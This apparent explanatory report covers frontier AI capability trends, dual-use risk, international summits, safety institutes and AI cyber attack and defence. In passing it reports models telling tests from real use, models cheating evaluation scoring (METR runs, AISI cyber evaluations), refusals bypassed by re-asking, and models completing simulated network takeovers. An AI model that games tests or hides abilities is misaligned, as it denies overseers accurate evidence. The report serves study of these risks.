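# Frontier AI progress, dual-use risk and international safety commitments

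## What do "frontier model", "dual-use" and "safety commitment" mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They learn patterns from very large amounts of data, and a single model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Governments made them a subject of diplomacy in 2023. Since then, ministers have met at four international summits, developers have published promises about how they will test new models, and a few jurisdictions have written some of those practices into law. These efforts rest on the view that the most advanced models improve quickly and can be used for harm as well as good, so no country or company can manage the risk alone. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how "frontier model", "dual-use" and "safety commitment" are defined.

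### Frontier models and open weights

The usual definition of the frontier comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the UK government published. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, along with narrower systems that have similarly harmful potential. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same wording.

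A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as the one behind the newest paid version of a popular chatbot. The definition is relative and sets no threshold for size or test scores, so a model stops qualifying when better ones arrive, even if it has not changed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Bengio and colleagues list among their examples from early 2026, have already fallen behind newer releases. This matters for policy because a rule about "frontier models" stops applying to older models even though they keep their abilities, including harmful ones.

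They are hardest to control in open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot take back the weights or control how the model is used after release, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily.

### Why a model is harder to classify than a centrifuge

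"Dual-use" has two senses. In arms control, it describes technology with both civilian and military applications, and *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses it this way. AI policy mostly uses a wider sense, in which a dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, including crime, which the arms-control sense leaves out. The standard example in AI is finding software flaws, because someone who finds a flaw can either fix it or use it to break in.

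Many older technologies are dual-use but still fairly easy to classify. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes, and the product may be used in a power station or, after further enrichment, in a bomb. But the machine does only that one job, and inspectors can count the centrifuges in a hall and measure what they produce. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was used as a weapon in the First World War, but an official can still put a chemical on a list, set a threshold quantity and ask who is buying it.

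General-purpose models are much harder to monitor. Hickey takes two measures from research on arms control: distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use, and integration, or how far a technology has spread through both sectors. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey places general-purpose models close to this group because they are so easy to repurpose. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could, with some adaptation, sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence.

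Hickey argues that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart at every stage of a model's life. Computing power set aside for climate modelling can also run military simulations. Outsiders cannot be sure what a finished model would do after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. Software built on the model to optimise commercial deliveries can also plan military supply, though rules about who gets access help somewhat at this last stage. This reasoning is conceptual and not based on measurements, and Hickey allows that the same models might one day help analysts tell civilian activity from military. The argument still explains why export lists and inspectors' checklists are poorly suited to AI models.

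Another difference is that a centrifuge's makers know what it does. Bengio and colleagues point out that new AI capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a developer may learn that a model has a dual-use ability only by testing for it.

Even a single question can be hard to classify. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 deliberately ambiguous chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government testing centre. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, which is ambiguous because the process is the same whether the product is good or bad, and the question does not show which one the user wants. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They were right about half the time, and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. Models that recognised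 a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. These results do not show that anyone could make a weapon with the answers.

The hardware is a partial exception to this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares a missile silo, a fermenter and a cluster of AI chips. The silo is large, fixed and recognisable from above. The fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. The cluster falls in between. Outsiders can find it because it draws a great deal of power and needs thousands of advanced chips, but the same machines may be serving research, commercial products and military programmes. Hickey too considers computing power the most promising place to look.

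For these reasons, it is more useful to call particular abilities dual-use than to call a whole model dual-use, since that would apply the label to nearly everything the model does.

### Tests, thresholds and commitments

Applying the label based on abilities requires someone to measure them. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including what it could do in the hands of a malicious user. Evaluators worry that a test done with too little effort will make a model look safer than it is. They call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could leave a dangerous ability undetected.

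A model may do well on such a test and still make little difference if a search engine would have served the user equally well. Uplift measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other tools available to them. Suppose 30 out of 100 novice bakers produce a decent loaf using web search, and 45 out of another 100 do so when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the baseline. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what a person already knows, and by that definition a good library book also provides plenty of uplift. Methods for evaluating uplift are not settled either, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance open for comment until 22 February 2027.

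A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks, which thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

A safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a government to do things of this kind. How far others can rely on it depends on verification, meaning the ways one party can check that another is keeping a commitment. For example, an athlete's blood sample is used to verify a promise not to dope. Verification is harder between states. Daley describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. The Soviet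 Union offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

### The argument in four steps

The Bletchley Declaration contains, in compressed form, the case for international action on frontier AI:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing fast.
2. Some of those capabilities are dual-use, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology.
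3. The harm they can do crosses borders.
4. Countries and companies must therefore coordinate their commitments.

The signatories wrote of a "rapid and uncertain rate of change", of possible catastrophic harm, and of risks that are "inherently international in nature".

The first three steps are factual claims, so evidence can bear on each. Step two needs care because an ability that helps attackers also helps defenders, so more dual-use capability does not necessarily mean more harm. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

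Step four follows from the other three only with the added premise that acting alone leaves countries and companies worse protected than acting together. This could be because a careful country stays exposed to a careless one, or because a careful company loses ground to its rivals. But some cross-border problems can largely be handled alone. Computer viruses cross borders, for example, but most patching happens locally, and a country can do much of it on its own. Someone who rejects the premise can accept rapid progress, dual-use abilities and cross-border harm and still reject the conclusion.

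"Coordinate" is also a vague word. It could mean that governments exchange test results, agree on common thresholds, or sign a treaty with inspectors. The governments at Bletchley chose a fairly loose version, writing that such risks are "best addressed through international cooperation" while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". An argument that justifies shared testing may not be strong enough to justify a treaty.

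Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Models change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave its population exposed if it waits for proof.

### Voluntary or binding, national or international

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, like a shop's announcement that it will stop selling energy drinks to children. A binding rule is a duty in law or treaty that an authority can enforce or a state is legally obliged to keep, like the ban on selling those children alcohol. Either kind can cover one country or many, so an international agreement need not be a treaty, and a national policy need not be a law.

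| | National | International |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities (2026) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| **Binding** | California's Bot Disclosure Act | European Union's AI Act |

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised its framework in August 2026. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not compare what developers did with what they had agreed to. The Bletchley Declaration is public and has far more parties, but it uses the verbs "resolve", "encourage" and "affirm", and sets no penalty.

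The California act is binding, but it is a state law and applies within one country. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe it as a requirement that automated agents identify themselves to people online. That is far removed from catastrophic risk, but it is enforceable. The AI Act has legal force across the EU's member states, though it is an unusual international rule because the EU has its own legislature and courts. Most binding rules between countries are treaties, which can be weak for lack of verification. Daley notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification.

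Signed documents differ in legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI terminology while technology executives signed their own accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order directs federal agencies, but a company's signature on an accord creates no comparable legal duty unless a law or contract imposes one.

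### The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, so that the government can check developers' claims. The UK set one up in 2023, and Ritchie and colleagues stress that it did so without regulating the development of frontier models. An institute can therefore exist in a country where nobody has the legal power to hold back a model that does badly in its tests.

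Some of the names have changed. The UK body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which NIST describes as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The newest name matches the September order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under the definition quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. Researchers normally use it for hypothetical machines that outdo people in every domain, but its use in American documents does not imply that such machines exist.

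The institutes have had a common network since November 2024, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It too has dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government coordinates it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member of the network. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, eliciting capabilities and making results comparable. If two institutes get different results for the same model, they need to be able to tell whether the difference comes from the model or from their testing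 methods.

The *International AI Safety Report* instead reviews the published science. The governments at Bletchley asked for it, and the UK government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it, with over 100 experts contributing in all. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The 29 nations include China but not the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so nominating a panel member does not amount to endorsing the report.

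The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) titled its summary *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, but the "solutions" are findings about risk management, for instance that several layers of safeguards are more robust than one. The second edition appeared in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it is a reliable source for older findings but not for the newest models.

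### The summits

Bletchley Park was the first in a series, and each host has produced or gathered support for a main text.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
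| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 (as scheduled) | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet |

The summit's title has changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with prosperity and safe use as the two priorities, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. NDTV (2026) reported that the Geneva meeting will run back to back with a United Nations agency's yearly AI conference. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the next summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

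## How fast are frontier models improving?

The case for international action starts from the claim that frontier models' capabilities are growing fast. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave some examples in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in October 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, had risen from about 75% to 85% since December 2024. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, researchers call it saturated because they can no longer use it to rank the models. Models keep outgrowing tests in this way, so checking the claim requires a measure that outlasts individual tests.

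Researchers have two main ways around this. They either merge many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale, or measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates its index from 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so a plain average would favour models tested on the easier ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

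The calculation first adjusts raw benchmark scores for guessing and faulty questions, as Epoch AI describes in its notes on the benchmarks. Blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a raw score of 25% counts as zero. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 57% should count as full marks.

Then Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the scores at once. Each AI model *m* gets a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which describes how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The expected score is

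$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 169 on the index should score 87% on it, and a model at 174 should score 92%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, both would score above 99%, and the result would hardly help to separate them. Models that took both old and new benchmarks link the easy end of the scale to the hard end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, adds that the resulting series can be used to detect sudden accelerations in progress.

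The units are a convention. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

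Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability. On this view, a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another but poor evidence of how much better. This is a strong objection to phrases like "twice as capable". It is a weaker objection to the claim that models are improving, since the ranking of old and new models is not in doubt.

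### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, uses a unit that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group arrives at it:

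1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time.
2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, six times each, with software tools that let it act on a computer. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
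4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon. METR also reports the point where it crosses 80%.

Suppose a model succeeds on two-thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, its 80% horizon is only about half an hour, so the headline number depends a good deal on the reliability level chosen.

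A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. It doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours of office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the project, so a fairer comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

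The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the forecast went out of date within weeks.

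That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks, and the model was passing most of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart could still show that the newest models exceeded the old range, but not by how much.

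METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

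This split arises because developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best where a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning also helps to explain why progress has sped up. Epoch AI tested four measures and found that progress on three of them, including its own index and METR's horizon, had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards. Models trained to reason at length before answering were improving about two to three times as fast as models without that training. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, so the date and size of the change remain uncertain.

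### Sixteen months between summits

One way to judge this pace is to compare it with the time between international summits. The Geneva summit is planned for June 2027, 16 months after the New Delhi summit of February 2026. At 14 index points a year, the best score would rise by roughly 19 points (14 × 16/12) in that time. That is nearly four times the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the previous record, and about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On the invented benchmark above, a 19-point gain would take a model from 50% to 87%.

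The index rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), or about 19 points a year.

| Measure | Assumed pace | Change over 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 19 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 19 points a year | 26 points |
| Time horizon | doubles every 7 months | about 5 times as long |
| Time horizon | doubles every 4 months | 16 times as long |

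These are extrapolations, and the time horizon rows extend a trend into a range that METR has had trouble measuring. But even the slowest row implies that ministers in Geneva will be discussing noticeably different models from the ones their officials studied for New Delhi. The *International AI Safety Report* has already faced this problem, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote their October 2025 article to explain why they were publishing an update between annual editions.

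### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Past trends would be a poor guide if AI began to do much of the work of improving AI. Each model would help build the next one sooner, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Public benchmark scores would show this acceleration after a delay, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal information to study this question. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints METR's summary of what it saw. The evidence included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered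 too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's previous published estimate was 1.7. Infobae attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October.

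A faster rise in the index does not by itself show that AI is the cause. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power at a faster rate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace.

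In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff gave a far larger estimate, saying the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a similar caution, reporting eight times as much code per engineer per day but adding that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

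Outsiders cannot check most of the case that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which relied on redacted material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

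The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to do so. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. It has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also lists weaknesses in its own estimate. The index favours tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it, but further automation could push the rate higher. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about this several times during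 the assessment.

Anthropic's safety framework already included a capability threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached this threshold. On 10 November, in an amended S-1, the filing a US company submits before selling shares to the public, it stated that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the filing is compatible with METR's estimate but does not confirm it.

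### Strong scores, uneven work

Both measures, and METR's assessment, rely on tasks with clear right answers. Results on ordinary work are weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that agents completed 46% of its research teams' tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

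Naam has a good case that agents' time horizon on real research tasks is shorter than METR's estimates suggest. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's tasks had suggested about 12 hours for a model released early in the year. However, the same figures suggest that the length of real research tasks agents can handle more than doubled in seven months. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks needing four to eight hours, a higher rate than they achieved in March on tasks half as long.

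Models still fail half the time at METR's headline horizon and one time in five at its stricter one. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects a similar pace of improvement at higher reliability levels, but that pace does not show how reliably a given model would complete a long chain of work, where small error rates add up.

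### From general capability to danger

How much reliability matters depends on the harm. Someone who can easily try again, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success. With a 20% chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in 89% of cases. Real attempts are less independent than that, as GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of its tasks suggest. Reliability matters more when one mistake ruins the whole project. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of going right, works only 54% of the time.

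Progress is also fastest where a computer can check the answer. This gives some reason to expect dangerous abilities to arrive earlier in hacking, where a program can test whether a break-in works, than in biology, where testing may take weeks of laboratory work. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different time horizons, so how well a model programs is a poor guide to how well it does other work.

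Karnofsky's broader lesson for governments, in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), is that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that a model will soon do it too. This is a good argument for testing early and often, but a weaker basis for choosing particular rules, because it applies to nearly every imaginable risk and gives no way to rank them.

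The general trend is most useful for estimating how much warning governments would get. If a dangerous ability appeared 14 index points above today's best model, they would have about a year at the long-run pace and six months at twice that pace. But Epoch AI points out that an index value is an abstract number, and nobody has established the value at which a model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. Evaluators have to test for that ability directly and measure how much the model helps.

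## How do models change cyber attack and defence?

Hacking ability is fairly easy to test, but it is harder to decide whether a high score is worrying. Most attacks on software start from a flaw, such as a website letting any logged-in user open other users' records. To find a flaw, someone reads the code or probes the running program, guesses where the programmer assumed too much, and confirms the guess by making the program misbehave. The skill is dual-use because attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way.

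A developer therefore can't remove a model's ability to attack and keep its ability to defend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work.

After the discovery, the defender has the longer job. Someone has to write a repair, or patch, and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Suppose defenders get a model that can find a certain flaw *L* months before attackers get an equally good one, and the repair takes *R* months from discovery to installation. Users then stay exposed for

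$$\max(0,\; R - L)$$

months. With a lead of five months, a phone that updates itself within a month is never exposed, while a hospital that needs nine months is exposed for four. If a device's maker has gone out of business, the repair never comes and the exposure has no end. This is a simplification, since attackers also find flaws without models, and a published patch can show them where to look. But it does separate the three things that decide who gains: how fast defenders repair, who gets the best models first, and how much software nobody maintains.

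### What the UK institute has measured

AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. At the apprentice level, the best models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

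Those figures are now out of date. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

The institute also measures time horizons, as METR does, but for hacking and at a stricter 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on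 every attempt.

These tests both understate and overstate what models can do. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task so that results stay comparable over the years. This limit makes recent models look weaker than they are, because without it they succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a model look stronger than it is.

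Real intrusions also require many steps in the right order, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

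These simulated networks are easier to attack than a bank's. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI accepts that its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended systems. The results are better evidence of how models would perform against small organisations with no security staff, whose networks are more like the simulated ones.

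Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their arguments, including that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but for governments, two companies reaching the same level within weeks is more worrying than one. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest abilities.

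Restricting access to a model helps only until someone releases an equally capable one without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones to estimate how long that takes. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and matched one from seven months earlier on the ranges. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. One model occasionally refused a task, and they simply asked again. A long attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models.

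This gap is the closest thing to a measurement of *L*. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would be due between August and November 2026. AISI did not predict that timing, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open-weight developers might take longer to repeat it. In July, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American closed models.

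### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders have been using their lead to look for flaws. By mid-November, organisations that keep public records of software flaws had logged more than 100,000 for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Most of these flaws were already in the code and have only now been noticed, so the higher count does not mean that software got worse.

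The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, because the share should have risen if models had made attacks easier across the board. But the total number of recorded flaws doubled. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with at most about 700 of those recorded the year before. The 2026 number may also rise, because attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw and victims take months to notice.

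Repairs depend on who owns the software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft employs engineers and has a system for delivering updates to its customers. Many other widely used programs belong to open-source projects that a handful of volunteers maintain in their spare time.

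In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the reports may have been recent and some repairs may be missing from the ledger, so the true rate could be higher. Even so, thousands of people and companies now depend on maintainers who still have a long list of known flaws to fix.

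Models can write patches as well as find flaws, which should help. But a maintainer still has to check that the report is real and the patch works, and a hospital still has to find a quiet hour to install it. Finding flaws has become much easier, but checking and installing patches has not kept up, so for now *R* is the larger problem.

### HAWK and the dispute over cryptography

A weakness in an encryption method takes longer to repair than a flaw in a single program, because a vast number of products use the same method and both ends of a connection have to switch to a new one before the connection is safe.

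HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, some of them researchers in the Netherlands (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher at Anthropic, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys.

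Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a key's strength in bits reduces that work to its square root. If the strength falls from 128 bits to 64, the number of steps needed to break the key falls from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had been relying on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither this attack nor a second one, on a shortened version of the common cipher AES, affected any system in use.

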